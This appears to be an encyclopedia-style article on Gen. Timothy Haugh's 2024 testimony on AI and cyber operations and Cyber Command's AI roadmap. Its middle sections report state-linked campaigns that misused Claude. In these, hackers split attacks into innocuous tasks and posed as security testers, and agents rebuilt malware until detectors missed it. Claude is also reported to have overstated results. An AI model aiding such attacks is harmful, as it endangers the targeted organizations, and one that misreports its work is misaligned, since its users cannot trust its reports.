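# Gen. Timothy Haugh's 2024 congressional testimony on artificial intelligence and cyber operations

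## The April 2024 hearings and what the record contains

Gen. Timothy Haugh of the US Air Force led US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA) from February 2024 to April 2025. On April 10 and 11, 2024, he testified at three hearings of the Senate and House Armed Services Committees during Congress's review of the defense budget request. Artificial intelligence (AI) took up a small part of his written testimony. He forecast that China and Russia would use AI to develop autonomous cyber weapons, meaning software that chooses and carries out the steps of an attack without a person directing each one. He also described a five-year plan for bringing AI into American cyber operations. The rest of the testimony covered foreign hacking, the 2024 elections, surveillance law, and the command's staff, budget and organization.

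### Haugh and the two organizations he led

Cyber Command is responsible for the US military's operations in cyberspace. It defends the Defense Department's networks, supports other military commands with cyber operations, and counters foreign hackers who threaten critical infrastructure or elections. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a short guide for members of Congress, Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered its creation in June 2009 as part of US Strategic Command. In 2018 it became a combatant command, one of the military's top-level operational commands. The armed services supply its offensive and defensive teams, which make up the Cyber Mission Force. For fiscal 2025 Congress gave the command about $2.7 billion for operations, procurement and research.

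The NSA is the US agency for signals intelligence, the interception of foreign communications and other electronic signals. It is also responsible for securing the government systems that carry classified and other national security information. The NSA and US Cyber Command are both headquartered at Fort Meade, Maryland, and one officer leads both, an arrangement officials call the dual hat.

In his written testimony to the Senate committee, *Posture Statement of General Timothy D Haugh*, Haugh (2024) defended the dual hat by citing a 2022 study. He said the study found that separate leaders for Cyber Command and the National Security Agency would make protecting national security more costly and less decisive. The secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence, who have a stake in how the two organizations fit together, sponsored the study. The Congressional Research Service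 has since listed a study independent of both sponsors as an option for Congress. Sen. Roger Wicker, the committee's senior Republican, said in his April 2024 opening remarks that he and the Democratic chairman, Jack Reed, both supported the dual hat (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, *Senator Wicker Leads Armed Services Republicans in CYBERCOM, SOCOM Hearing*, 2024).

Haugh was Cyber Command's deputy commander when the Senate committee considered his nomination in July 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Cybercom nominee urges lawmakers to pass policy and spending bills*. He succeeded Gen. Paul Nakasone the following February. In April, Wicker said Haugh had held the two posts for only a very short time and asked for his early impressions of the dual-hat arrangement.

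The Trump administration dismissed Haugh on April 3, 2025, and the Pentagon's spokesman gave no reason, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NSA Director, an Air Force General, Fired with No Cause Stated*. The usual term is three years, as The Record's *Haugh fired from leadership of NSA, Cyber Command* (2025) noted, and he had served little more than one. Hubenko (2025), in *Trump fires NSA chief, far-right activist takes credit*, reported that President Trump had apparently acted at the urging of Laura Loomer, a far-right activist. Members of both parties criticized the dismissal. At a House hearing that May, covered in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Worried by CYBERCOM Firings, Lawmakers Dig Into Hiring Challenges*, the Republican subcommittee chairman Don Bacon called Haugh the most cyber-experienced officer ever to hold the position and said removing him had served no national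 security interest.

Army Lt. Gen. William Hartman, the deputy commander of Cyber Command, then served as acting head of both organizations for nearly a year. The administration passed him over for the permanent post, DefenseScoop (2026) reported, and in December 2025 nominated Army Lt. Gen. Joshua Rudd, the deputy commander of US Indo-Pacific Command. Some Democrats objected to Rudd's lack of cyber experience, but the Senate confirmed him on March 10, 2026, by 71 votes to 29, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump NSA, Cyber Command Pick Confirmed by Senate After Holdup* (2026). Cyber Command's five-year AI plan dates from September 2023, and the command had four leaders in the roughly two and a half years that followed: Nakasone, Haugh, Hartman and Rudd.

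### Three hearings in two days

Each year, before drafting the defense authorization bill, which sets military policy and authorizes spending, the armed services committees call in senior commanders. Each commander submits a posture statement, a written account of the threats and the command's activities and plans, and then answers members' questions. The full title of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command* (2026), the transcript of the equivalent hearing two years later, gives the purpose as a review of the authorization request for the coming fiscal year. Commanders at these hearings are asking for money and authority as well as informing Congress, so their threat assessments warrant some caution when they come without supporting evidence. The public version of Haugh's statement had little room for such evidence.

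The full Senate committee met on April 10. Haugh appeared with Gen. Bryan Fenton, the head of US Special Operations Command, and Christopher Maier, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for special operations. The Pentagon's media service posted a recording, DVIDS's *Defense Officials Testify About Socom, Cybercom Before Senate* (2024), which runs two hours and 35 minutes. Only part of the hearing concerned Cyber Command. Sen. Angus King of Maine, for example, questioned Maier about terrorism, according to the Office of Senator Angus King's *We’re Taking Our Eye Off The Terrorism Ball* (2024).

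That afternoon, Haugh testified before the House subcommittee on cyber, information technologies and innovation. The hearing notice, House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Cyber in an Era of Persistent Engagement*, gave a 3:30 p.m. start and listed one other witness, Ashley Manning, then performing the duties of assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy. The public recording, *Defense Officials Testify About Military Operations in Cyberspace* (2024), is just under 57 minutes long.

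Haugh's third appearance, on April 11, was before the House subcommittee on intelligence and special operations. He testified with Milancy Harris, the acting undersecretary of defense for intelligence and security, and Lt. Gen. Jeffrey Kruse, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The hearing covered defense intelligence and its efforts to counter China. DVIDS's 92-minute recording, *Defense Intelligence Is Subject of House Hearing* (2024), gives the date as April 12, but Haugh's opening statement is dated April 11.

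Haugh's written statements for the first and third of these hearings are public. No written statement by him for the House cyber hearing is readily available, nor are printed transcripts of any of the three hearings or his answers to any written follow-up questions from members, though all of these may exist. For the House cyber hearing, there are a written statement by his fellow witness, *Statement of Ms. Ashley Manning* (Manning, 2024), and scattered press reports of what Haugh said aloud. One report, from the Air & Space Forces Association (AFA, 2024), quoted his praise for CyberPatriot, its cyber education program for young people, as a place to find recruits. The three recordings total just over five hours. Any measure of how much Haugh talked about AI based on the written statements omits those hours, when members may have raised the subject in their questions.

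### How much of the written testimony concerned AI

The Senate statement is the main source. It fills 12 pages and has about 3,770 words, of which two passages deal with AI.

The first passage, 104 words under the heading "Technology Change", comes at the end of the survey of threats, after China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, and criminals and terrorists. Haugh wrote that private companies were driving much of the innovation, and that automation and AI were making many parts of cyber operations faster and larger in scale, from collecting information to commanding forces. He gave China's investments in AI, cloud computing and 5G mobile networks as an example. The passage's last sentence is the forecast about autonomous weapons.

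The second passage is 216 words long and comes just before the conclusion. Haugh argued there that advantage would go to whichever side was better at gathering data, building models from it, deploying and updating those models quickly, and keeping adversaries from doing the same. He then introduced the five-year AI roadmap that Congress had required in the fiscal 2023 defense act and named its main areas of work. He added that the command had already used forms of AI for years.

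Together the two AI passages come to 320 words, or 8.5 percent of the statement. This count is generous because it covers whole paragraphs, including sentences about data systems and innovation in general. By this count, the AI passages are longer than the section on China, at about 240 words, or the one on Russia, at about 230, although China also comes up in many other places. Two-thirds of the words on AI concern what American forces would do with it. The forecast about Chinese and Russian weapons is one sentence, with no date, probability or example.

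Haugh did not mention the AI Security Center, which the NSA had announced in September 2023 to protect AI systems from theft and attack. The most likely reason is that the center belongs to the NSA, while the title page of the Senate statement identifies him only as commander of Cyber Command. That does not explain the next day's *Opening Statement of General Timothy D. Haugh* (Haugh, 2024), which gives his NSA title as well but still does not mention AI. However, the April 11 text is only about 450 words long and covers China, the workforce and surveillance law.

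The emphasis was somewhat different a year later. Drawing on Hartman's April 2025 posture statement, the Congressional Research Service identified three areas of strategic concern for the command: China, Russia, and the use of AI for American advantage while denying similar advantages to adversaries.

### What the hearings were mostly about

The Senate statement listed China first among the threats it covered. Haugh described the country as Cyber Command's closest competitor, with the largest cyber operations workforce in the world. He was particularly worried about pre-positioning, in which Chinese hackers gain access to the systems that run American critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies, and keep it for use in a crisis. US officials had warned Congress about this earlier in the year. Cyber Command and the NSA ran a joint China Outcomes Group to direct their response,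 and Haugh cited it as an example of what the dual hat made possible.

On Russia, he wrote that the war in Ukraine had diverted its cyber forces from their worldwide operations but had not ended those operations. He expected Moscow to try to influence the 2024 US election, as it had with earlier ones, and reported that a joint election security group had begun work well before the primaries. AFCEA's *U.S. Cyber Command*, a report on the week's testimony, emphasized the election threat. Nextgov's *Cyber Command deployed personnel on 22 missions in 17 countries last year* (2024) led with the "hunt forward" missions of 2023, in which American teams look for hostile hackers on the networks of partner countries. Those missions had led to the public release of more than 90 samples of malicious software. Nextgov considered the figures newsworthy because the command had not usually published them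 year by year.

The longest part of the statement was about the command itself. Haugh described "CYBERCOM 2.0", a review meant to give the defense secretary options for the future of the cyber force, including how to recruit and train it. Congress had also given the command direct control over more than $2 billion in budget authority, a change he called transformational. He reported that security and personnel checks took 25 percent less time and that hiring for more than 250 civilian vacancies had sped up. Wicker's opening remarks covered attacks on infrastructure, CYBERCOM 2.0, readiness and the dual hat, and did not mention AI.

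The pressing issue that week was the renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. Haugh told the House intelligence subcommittee that there was no substitute for it and promised to discuss the controls that protect Americans' privacy. Wicker and Reed also wanted Congress to renew it in good time.

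### Senator King and the question of deterrence

The best-documented exchange of the Senate hearing was about deterrence, which means discouraging attackers by convincing them that an attack will fail or do them more harm than good. Senator Angus King, an independent who sits with the Democrats, had pressed Haugh on the subject at Haugh's confirmation hearing in July 2023, according to his office's *King Encourages Cyber Command and NSA Nominee to Prioritize Cyber Deterrence* (2023). The Washington Times (2024) reported that King raised it again on April 10, complaining that the United States patches and defends its systems and imposes sanctions afterwards, but that "we really don't have a deterrence strategy". He wanted one that included an offensive capability.

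Haugh disagreed, saying that China and Russia "understand our capabilities", and offered to go through examples with King in the closed session. In public, he described the Pentagon's approach as "integrated deterrence", by which he meant working with private companies and allies to strengthen their shared defenses while building capabilities that other countries could not match.

The two men may have had different things in mind. King was objecting to a series of intrusions that nobody had prevented. Haugh's written statement had set the narrower aim of deterring China from using its existing access to attack the United States. That policy can succeed even if hackers sit unnoticed in a utility's network for years, so the intrusions alone do not refute him. The lack of an attack is only weak evidence for his position, though, because China may have had no crisis in which it wanted to launch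 one. If he had better evidence, it was in the examples he kept for the closed session, which the public cannot assess.

King did not think private assurances were enough. In May 2025, a month after Haugh's dismissal, he raised the subject again with Katie Sutton, the nominee for the Pentagon's top cyber policy post. He argued that the whole world knows the American doctrine on nuclear weapons, and that other countries should be just as sure of a response if they attack the United States in cyberspace (DefenseScoop, 2025).

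## The forecast that China and Russia would build autonomous cyber weapons

Haugh ended the survey of threats in his Senate statement by writing that Cyber Command expected China and Russia to use AI to develop "autonomous cyber weapon systems to optimize offensive cyber operations". He did not include Iran or North Korea, although he had just described both as increasingly capable in cyberspace. "Optimize" suggests improving attacks that the two countries already carry out, and could cover spying as well as sabotage.

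The forecast could mean either that programmers would use AI to build a weapon or that AI would be the part of the weapon that makes it autonomous. The difference matters because software can spread without AI or human direction, as computer worms have done since the 1980s by copying themselves from machine to machine. Programmers who used AI to write a new worm would fulfill the forecast on a literal reading, though Haugh probably had something more capable in mind.

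Haugh gave no date for the forecast, so it can never be proved wrong. He also did not say how confident he was, although he had written that Russia would "most likely" try to influence that year's election. He may have had classified evidence for the forecast, but The Washington Times reported that the examples he promised to give senators in closed session were about deterrence.

The nearest thing to public support for the forecast is the sentence just before it. Haugh wrote there that China's investment in AI, cloud computing and 5G, along with its "smart cities" programs and large industrial base, was guiding its use of data and AI for strategic advantage. Smart cities use networks of sensors and cameras to manage services, and they produce a great deal of data. This shows that China had the money, computing power and engineers to build autonomous cyber weapons, but not that it had decided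 to build them, since the same investments have civilian uses. Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, told Congress that year that President Xi was counting on AI and other technologies to raise productivity and growth (Haines (2024), in *DNI Haines Opening Statement as Delivered*).

The Washington think tank CNAS called the public evidence of Chinese forces fielding specific AI systems "sparse" (CNAS 2024). It cited a Center for Security and Emerging Technology study of 343 Chinese military equipment contracts, which found seven areas of AI investment. The closest to Haugh's subject was information and electronic warfare. Haugh offered no supporting point for his forecast about Russia.

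### Degrees of autonomy

Whether the forecast has come true depends on how much people still decide during an attack. In an assisted attack, people do the hacking and use an AI model to help with tasks such as translation, research or fixing code. In a supervised attack, AI carries out most steps while people choose the targets and approve the important moves. In an undirected attack, people at most set a general goal, and the software picks targets, plans and adapts by itself.

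Many supervised attacks count as autonomous if the definition requires only that no person direct each step. A stricter definition, under which the weapon must work alone, would include only undirected attacks.

Building a weapon is also different from misusing a commercial product. A government that builds one controls it and can use it at any time. Hackers who log in to an American company's model depend on that company, which can monitor and close their accounts. In practice the two overlap, because hackers can write their own software to direct an attack and rent the model that carries it out.

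Haugh's forecast went well beyond the public evidence at the time, which was only of hackers using AI to assist their work. In February 2024, two months before the hearings, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had found five state-linked hacking groups using OpenAI's models and had shut their accounts. Two of the groups were Chinese, and the others were Russian, Iranian and North Korean. They had used the models for research, translation, coding help and drafting deceptive emails. The Russian group, which Microsoft linked to military intelligence, had looked up satellite and radar technology. The companies had seen no new kinds of attack.

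### China

In mid-September 2025, seventeen months after Haugh testified, the American AI company Anthropic detected hackers using its Claude models to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic closed their accounts over the next ten days and notified the victims and the authorities.

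The hackers had built a system that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The hackers also posed as employees of security firms that were testing clients' defenses. Most of the tools the AI used were ordinary, publicly available security programs, and the custom work went into connecting them.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of requests. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours looking for a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. In another, Claude worked through a stolen database for two to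 six hours, and the person's part took five to twenty minutes.

The hackers supervised this attack. The percentage measures how much of the work the AI did, and the small share the hackers did included most of the important decisions. The AI also reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic described this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, at least with the models of 2025.

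Outsiders can check little of this account because Anthropic published neither its grounds for blaming the Chinese state nor the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other defenders look for the same hackers. Some security researchers complained about the missing traces at the time and doubted that AI had done so much of the work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, and its report recommends AI for cyber defense. Anthropic's next major account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), includes such traces for several newer campaigns but does not settle who was behind the 2025 one. It describes that campaign less firmly than the original report did, as "suspected" state-sponsored activity.

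Google has seen similar methods elsewhere, which makes Anthropic's general picture more believable. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a suspected Chinese state-linked hacker using AI agents, programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One agent kept a running record of the target's systems and switched between scanning tools by itself, and other agents looked for weaknesses and tested them. Google judged that such tools could work with little human oversight, but found that hackers still used AI mostly for research and troubleshooting, as ordinary users do.

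A third case comes closer to building weapons, but its link to the Chinese government is uncertain. In 2026, Anthropic described a group of Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, who had targeted about fifty organizations. The group used Claude around the clock to search for unknown flaws in security products and write code that exploited them. One automated process produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Separately, thirteen AI agents ran unsupervised on a schedule to collect public material, including American military documents.

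CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* credited the exploit work to two Chinese undergraduates, although Anthropic had described a larger team with two student members. One of the students had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The material the group collected matched the interests of a state intelligence service, but the group concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, which would be unexpected for a foreign intelligence operation. Anthropic did not attribute the group to the state.

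### Russia

The best-documented Russian case is also in Anthropic's 2026 report, which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. A spying campaign targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The targets included ministries, embassies, military and intelligence bodies, and makers of drones and drone parts. The hackers stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system from one target, then spent several days working out how the product was built.

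Anthropic wrote that its attribution was consistent with public reporting that tied the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, which the US government has linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. One of the hackers spoke Russian, and their methods and choice of targets fitted Russian state spying. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) called the campaign "suspected Russia-linked", which is fair because the evidence is strong but circumstantial.

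The hackers used AI at every stage, from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Most notably, AI agents checked whether security products could detect the hackers' malicious software and, if so, changed and rebuilt it until it passed unnoticed. People mainly stepped in to improve the agents' instructions. Once defenders learn to recognize a tool, an attacker needs time and money to replace it. Defenders have long relied on that delay and expense, which this process reduces. Anthropic said only that attackers could now outrun new detection methods "at least in theory".

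Read literally, Haugh's sentence fits this case better than the Chinese campaign of 2025. The Russian hackers used AI to develop and repair their own malware, while the Chinese group relied mostly on existing tools. But a person still made each targeting decision, so this attack was also supervised, except for some scheduled jobs that copied data from accounts the hackers had already taken over.

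In a less dramatic case, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that hackers linked to Russia had attacked Ukrainian organizations with two malicious programs, padded with harmless AI-written code that made them look innocent. One program checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times, only to resemble routine activity. This was an assisted attack, because the AI helped write the software but did not run it.

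The most autonomous operations that Anthropic found came from criminals and a lone political activist, not from either government. Their AI agents worked on several victims at once for hours or days with little supervision. Some of these operations used attack software that anyone can download for free. Haugh's forecast was about two powerful states and did not cover small groups, which were using similar methods within about two years. More autonomy did not always mean more damage, though, because according to Anthropic, a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

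### Weapons the public would not see

These cases came to light largely because American companies look for misuse of their own products or investigate attacks on their customers. A Chinese or Russian agency that ran a model on its own computers might leave no such record. Most of the public evidence is therefore about hackers who misuse commercial models rather than weapons that governments build for themselves, so the lack of a known Chinese or Russian weapon of this kind is weak evidence that none exists.

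Governments can avoid being watched by downloading an open-weight model, which its developer has released for anyone to run, instead of training a leading model themselves. The open-weight model might be less capable, but an intelligence service could well accept that in exchange for privacy.

A March 2026 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy set a much higher standard for autonomy. It defined "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" as systems that could run whole campaigns by themselves and match the work of tens of experienced hackers over several months, with a budget of at least $1 million. *When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security article by the report's researchers, suggested that the 2025 campaign could be read as a government trying out autonomy piece by piece. The researchers thought systems meeting the full standard might be feasible before the end of the decade.

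The researchers made that estimate by extrapolating from recent trends, and they acknowledged the limits of doing so. They cited tests by the security firm Irregular in which leading models' success rate on expert-level hacking problems rose from almost zero in mid-2025 to 60 percent late that fall. The estimate may already be too cautious. Weeks later, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic first gave access to a limited group of companies so they could test their defenses. None of the cyberattacks in Anthropic's 2026 report used Mythos or the company's other top models, so the known cases do not show what hackers could do with the best AI available.

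### What Haugh's successors told Congress

Later commanders spoke of foreign AI use with more certainty but did not repeat the forecast in their passages on AI. On April 9, 2025, six days after Haugh's dismissal, his acting successor, William J. Hartman, told a Senate subcommittee that new technologies were not a direct threat in themselves. *Posture Statement of Lieutenant General William J. Hartman* (Hartman, 2025) listed Cyber Command's uses of AI, including collecting information, detecting threats and exploiting weaknesses in other systems. It added that there was "no inherent obstacle" to adversaries using AI in similar ways, or going further. Hartman also wrote that automation and autonomy were producing real weapons around the world, but he did not say that China or Russia had built autonomous cyber weapons.

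A year later, Rudd (2026) presented the possibility as fact in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, writing that "adversaries employ AI for similar purposes as we do." He did not name the adversaries or give an example.

Rudd told senators little more in person. At the April 2026 hearing, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, Sen. Jim Banks asked how the Chinese military was using AI in its operations. Rudd said he would rather discuss the details in a closed session. When Banks pressed him, he agreed it was "quite clear" that the Chinese military was using AI, which could mean anything from planning supplies to guiding missiles. Katie Sutton, by then the assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, was more specific about cyberspace. She said AI was speeding up every stage of an attack and that adversaries were using it, but she did not say how much of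 an attack they could automate.

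## How US cyber forces were to adopt AI

The longer of Haugh's two passages on AI was about American forces. He said that advantage goes to the side that gains and keeps a lead in data and models, and that people, data, organization and infrastructure were critical to future success. If so, Cyber Command needed a planned program to improve all four, and he presented the five-year AI roadmap as that program.

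Congress had ordered the roadmap more than a year before Haugh testified, so he was partly justifying a plan the command already had to carry out. His reasoning remained in use after he left, and Rudd repeated the sentence about advantage almost word for word in April 2026.

### The case for a planned program

Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organization, gave Haugh's view some support at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in March 2025. He said military history suggests that the ability to adopt a new technology matters more than making the breakthrough first (hearing transcript, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities*, 2025). As a possible exception, he described a future AI so good at finding flaws that the first country to have it could launch a cyberattack and leave its enemy unable to strike back in cyberspace. In that case, a lead of a few months could matter more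 than years of careful adoption.

Sutton (2026) emphasized speed more, telling House members in *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton* that "first movers" who adopted AI rapidly would gain advantages over "fast followers". She offered little evidence for this claim.

Haugh also said in his statement that the private sector drives many innovations, which weakens his argument about building models. When companies build the best models and sell access to them, other countries' hackers can use them too, as Chinese and Russian groups have done with Claude. Such models give Cyber Command little advantage over its opponents. It may get more from data that only it holds, such as records of attacks on military networks, and from operators who know how to apply a model to that data.

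Dan Tadross of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI systems, said at the March 2025 hearing that the US government leads the world in producing data but leaves nearly all of it unused. His company would profit from fixing this, but Cyber Command saw a similar problem and included data standards in its first request for dedicated AI funding.

Later statements support Haugh's emphasis on people and infrastructure. In April 2025, Hartman told a Senate subcommittee that the command had filled only a little over half of its civilian posts, many of them new, and that a hiring freeze was keeping recruits out (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Department of Defense Authorization Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026*, 2025). In August 2026, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said his forces would never have enough computing power, according to DefenseScoop's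 *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents*.

Procurement has been a serious obstacle. Haugh acknowledged that it needed to be faster, but did not list it among his four critical elements. Hartman wrote to senators that startups often move too quickly for the government's deliberate buying process, and that small companies struggle with its security rules. Sutton also considered the department's acquisition system too slow.

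The main objection to a five-year plan is that AI models improve faster than large institutions can adopt them, and slow buying strengthens that objection. Congress ordered the roadmap in December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Officials finished it in September 2023, and the command's first dedicated AI budget line was for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. Any model the planners had in mind in 2023 was out of date by then. Clean data, trained staff and secure computers stay useful longer because every new model needs them. A long plan makes sense for those if the command chooses its models in short trials, and it has roughly followed this approach.

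### What Congress required

U.S. Congress' *FY2023 NDAA, Section 1554* (2022), part of the annual defense act, gave the head of Cyber Command and the Defense Department's chief information officer 270 days to write a five-year plan for "rapidly adopting and acquiring" AI for cyber forces. They had to coordinate with the department's chief digital and AI officer, its undersecretary for research, the director of the NSA, and the director of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology. Nakasone led both Cyber Command and the NSA, so he was responsible for writing the plan and was also one of the officials to be consulted on it. The act became law on December 23, 2022, which put the deadline in mid-September 2023. Haugh said the plan was completed that month.

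Congress wanted the plan to cover attack as well as defense. The authors had to identify uses of AI for securing military networks and for "cyber effects operations", which disrupt or damage an opponent's systems. They also had to cover the protection of AI systems and defense against hostile AI. Other required elements included:

- an inventory of the AI already in use, and of gaps in skills
- a way for operators to give developers feedback through exercises and experiments
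- a five-year threat assessment, with a comparison of American and foreign work on AI for cyber operations
- a detailed schedule with milestones, investments and expected spending
- interim and final measures of AI adoption for each activity.

Measures of adoption show how widely a force uses AI, but not whether it finds intruders sooner or makes fewer mistakes. Congress also asked for a "maturity model" describing the capabilities it wanted regardless of the technology, which could help fill this gap. The public cannot see how the plan handled the measures or the model, because Congress asked for a classified briefing on it. The briefing was due within 30 days of the plan's completion. Sen. Mike Rounds, the Republican chairman of the Senate cyber subcommittee, later said that Congress received the briefing in early 2024, which would be at least two months late if the plan was finished in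 September.

Haugh grouped the work into three areas: delivering AI for every kind of cyber mission, countering AI threats while taking up new opportunities, and enabling adoption through groundwork such as policy and standards. The work involved more than a dozen partner organizations. MeriTalk reported that the defense act included a $50 million increase for AI development at Cyber Command. An authorization act only permits spending, and Congress provides the money separately.

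### The AI task force

At the House cyber hearing on April 10, Haugh told members that the roadmap set out technologies the command wanted to experiment with, pilot and then provide to the force, according to DefenseScoop's *Cybercom establishes AI task force*. He also said officials expected to learn a lot from the AI task force about using AI to defend against threats and to act against them early. His written statement to the Senate that day did not mention the task force.

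Haugh described the plan more fully on April 17, at a conference hosted by Vanderbilt University. He credited DARPA, federally funded research centers and universities with supporting the command's earlier use of AI. The plan's purpose, he said, was "to move us from opportunistic AI application to systematic adoption", with choices based on the command's strategic and tactical goals. In opportunistic use, a team adopts a tool that happens to solve its problem, and other teams may never hear of it. A systematic approach would start from what the command needs and spread the tools that work. MeriTalk reported that he made the same point at a Baltimore conference that June.

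The task force's three aims closely followed the roadmap's areas of work. At Vanderbilt, however, Haugh spoke of policies and standards for "responsible, ethical, assured and secure" use of AI, language that does not appear in his Senate statement.

The command placed the task force inside the Cyber National Mission Force, which Haugh called the command's largest operational organization, according to GovCIO's *Cybercom Task Force is Working to Mitigate Future AI Threats*. He told another audience that the force's commander, Maj. Gen. Lorna Mahlock, could call on the team whenever she had a hard problem, Breaking Defense reported. Hartman later said headquarters had a good plan on paper and wanted to get AI into operations, so it moved most of the task force's staff to the force and hired more AI specialists.

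This brought the specialists close to people who could try their tools on real missions, but it left the rest of Cyber Command relying on a team that answered to one unit's commander. In its fiscal 2027 budget documents, the command proposed creating similar task forces across all its parts, which suggests that one was not enough.

### Pilots, budgets and results

Michael Clark, a deputy director of plans and policy at the command, presented the roadmap publicly in September 2024, a year after its completion, at a conference hosted by C3 AI, a software company. According to U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM Unveils AI Roadmap for Cyber Operations* (2024), the roadmap had more than 100 activities in areas such as security, national defense and moving supplies under threat. The command would begin with more than 60 pilot projects and 26 new initiatives. Clark said the task force would also have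 to address problems with recruiting, infrastructure and policy.

The task force runs pilots in 90-day cycles. Hartman told senators that it evaluates each tool, spreads it across the force if it works, and drops it if it doesn't. Short trials limit the harm from a bad choice and let the command try newer models every few months. But 90 days may be too short to test a defensive tool properly, because skilled intruders can stay hidden in a network for much longer.

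In April 2025 Rounds asked Hartman how the command had sped up the roadmap's milestones since DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model earlier that year. Rounds thought competitive advantage would now be measured in "weeks and months, not years". Hartman said the command had run pilots, which he called very successful, to secure the Defense Department's network, including its outer edge and individual devices. He said it had also put large language models, the technology behind chatbots, into its offensive tools and hunt forward teams' kits. He did not say which milestones the command had met, how many pilots had failed, or how much safer the network was.

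In his written answers after the hearing, he described more limited adoption. The command had not yet deployed AI "copilots" and agents to assist staff, and planned to start in fiscal 2026. Both accounts can be true if language models had reached some specialist teams but not the wider workforce. Hartman answered several other questions about AI in a classified annex, so senators may have better evidence than the public.

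Morgan Adamski, the command's executive director, came closer to reporting a result when she said generative AI was greatly reducing the time needed to analyze network traffic for malicious activity (Digital Watch, *US Cyber Command integrates generative AI for enhanced cybersecurity operations*). The time saved would be a real gain if analysts still detected intruders as accurately.

The command's dedicated AI spending began with a request for $5 million in fiscal 2026, out of a research budget of $1.3 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *Cyber Command creates new AI program in fiscal 2026 budget*. The money was for 90-day pilots and for common standards that would make data easier to use with AI. The request was not all new spending, because the command moved these funds from its operations budget. The command may have had more than $5 million available, since Rudd told senators in April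 2026 that Congress had made a "significant and strategic investment" in its AI.

Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026) reports that the command asked for $138 million for fiscal 2027. That is less than 1 percent of the nearly $20.5 billion that MeriTalk reported the department planned to spend on cyberspace activities that year. The command expected to need $124 million in fiscal 2028, $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030. The drop is hard to reconcile with Haugh's view that a side must sustain its lead and keep updating its models, but it may mean that other budgets will pay for tools once they leave research and development.

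The command promised that the 2027 funding would bring "measurable" improvements in intelligence gathering, offense, defense and shared foundations such as model training. For offense, it wanted to choose targets and plan missions faster. Officials could measure the speed of both, but the passages that Breaking Defense quoted include no numerical goals.

Rudd reported in April 2026 that many AI pilot projects were "having operational impacts today", but gave no example or number. He also said that a general at headquarters now led the AI effort, a role held by Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, who had become the command's first chief of AI the previous November. A year earlier, Tadross had complained that the United States was stuck in a "research and pilot mindset". Tadross was speaking as a vendor, but two years after Haugh's testimony the command still had mainly pilot projects to report.

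The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, citing Politico, reports that Rudd has also set up a joint task force with the NSA to speed the use of companies' AI models on highly classified networks. Intelligence agencies and cyber forces can make only limited use of the best models if they cannot run them on those networks. Haugh had included infrastructure among his critical elements in 2024, and that work was evidently unfinished.

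Army Cyber Command has described its use of AI in the most detail. The U.S. Army's *Speed as a weapon* describes the Defense Department's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026, under which the armed forces were to remove bureaucratic obstacles and use AI in every area. That April, Eubank set up Task Force Lexington, a group of eight to ten people who build AI agents for particular jobs. By August, his command had 17 groups that used agents to search the department's network every day, though he did not say how many intruders they had found. He told DefenseScoop that his team had deliberately avoided the leading commercial models, partly because of their cost. Rudd's task force was taking the opposite approach.

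### Human control

In his Senate statement, Haugh set no limits on American use of AI. He did not say which decisions people would still make, or who would approve an attack that AI had planned. Congress had not required the roadmap to cover human control either.

Nakasone had been more definite. In September 2023, when an audience member at the National Press Club asked about automating the analysis of threats and warnings, he replied that "our decisions are made by humans", according to the Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). He added that there would be "humans in the loop", which usually means that a person must act before a system proceeds. Since the question was about analysis, he may not have been thinking of attacks. "Decisions" could also mean either approving every step or approving only the operation as a whole.

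Discussing the NSA's AI work at Vanderbilt, Haugh said that AI "carries risk" and called for using it in a "carefully controlled, regulated and transparent manner". The risk he named was to the rights of American citizens. He did not repeat Nakasone's assurance that people would make the decisions.

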